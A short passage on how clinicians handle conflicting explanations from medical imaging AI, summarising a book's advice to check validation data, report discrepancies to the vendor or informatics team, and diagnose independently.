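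Until such results exist for a particular system, clinicians must decide how to handle an explanation that seems odd. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* considers a case in which one method highlights a lung tumour and another highlights the edge of the image. It advises against choosing the explanation that fits the doctor's own view, since this would defeat the purpose of checking. The doctor should instead consult the validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make her own diagnosis without deferring to either explanation.
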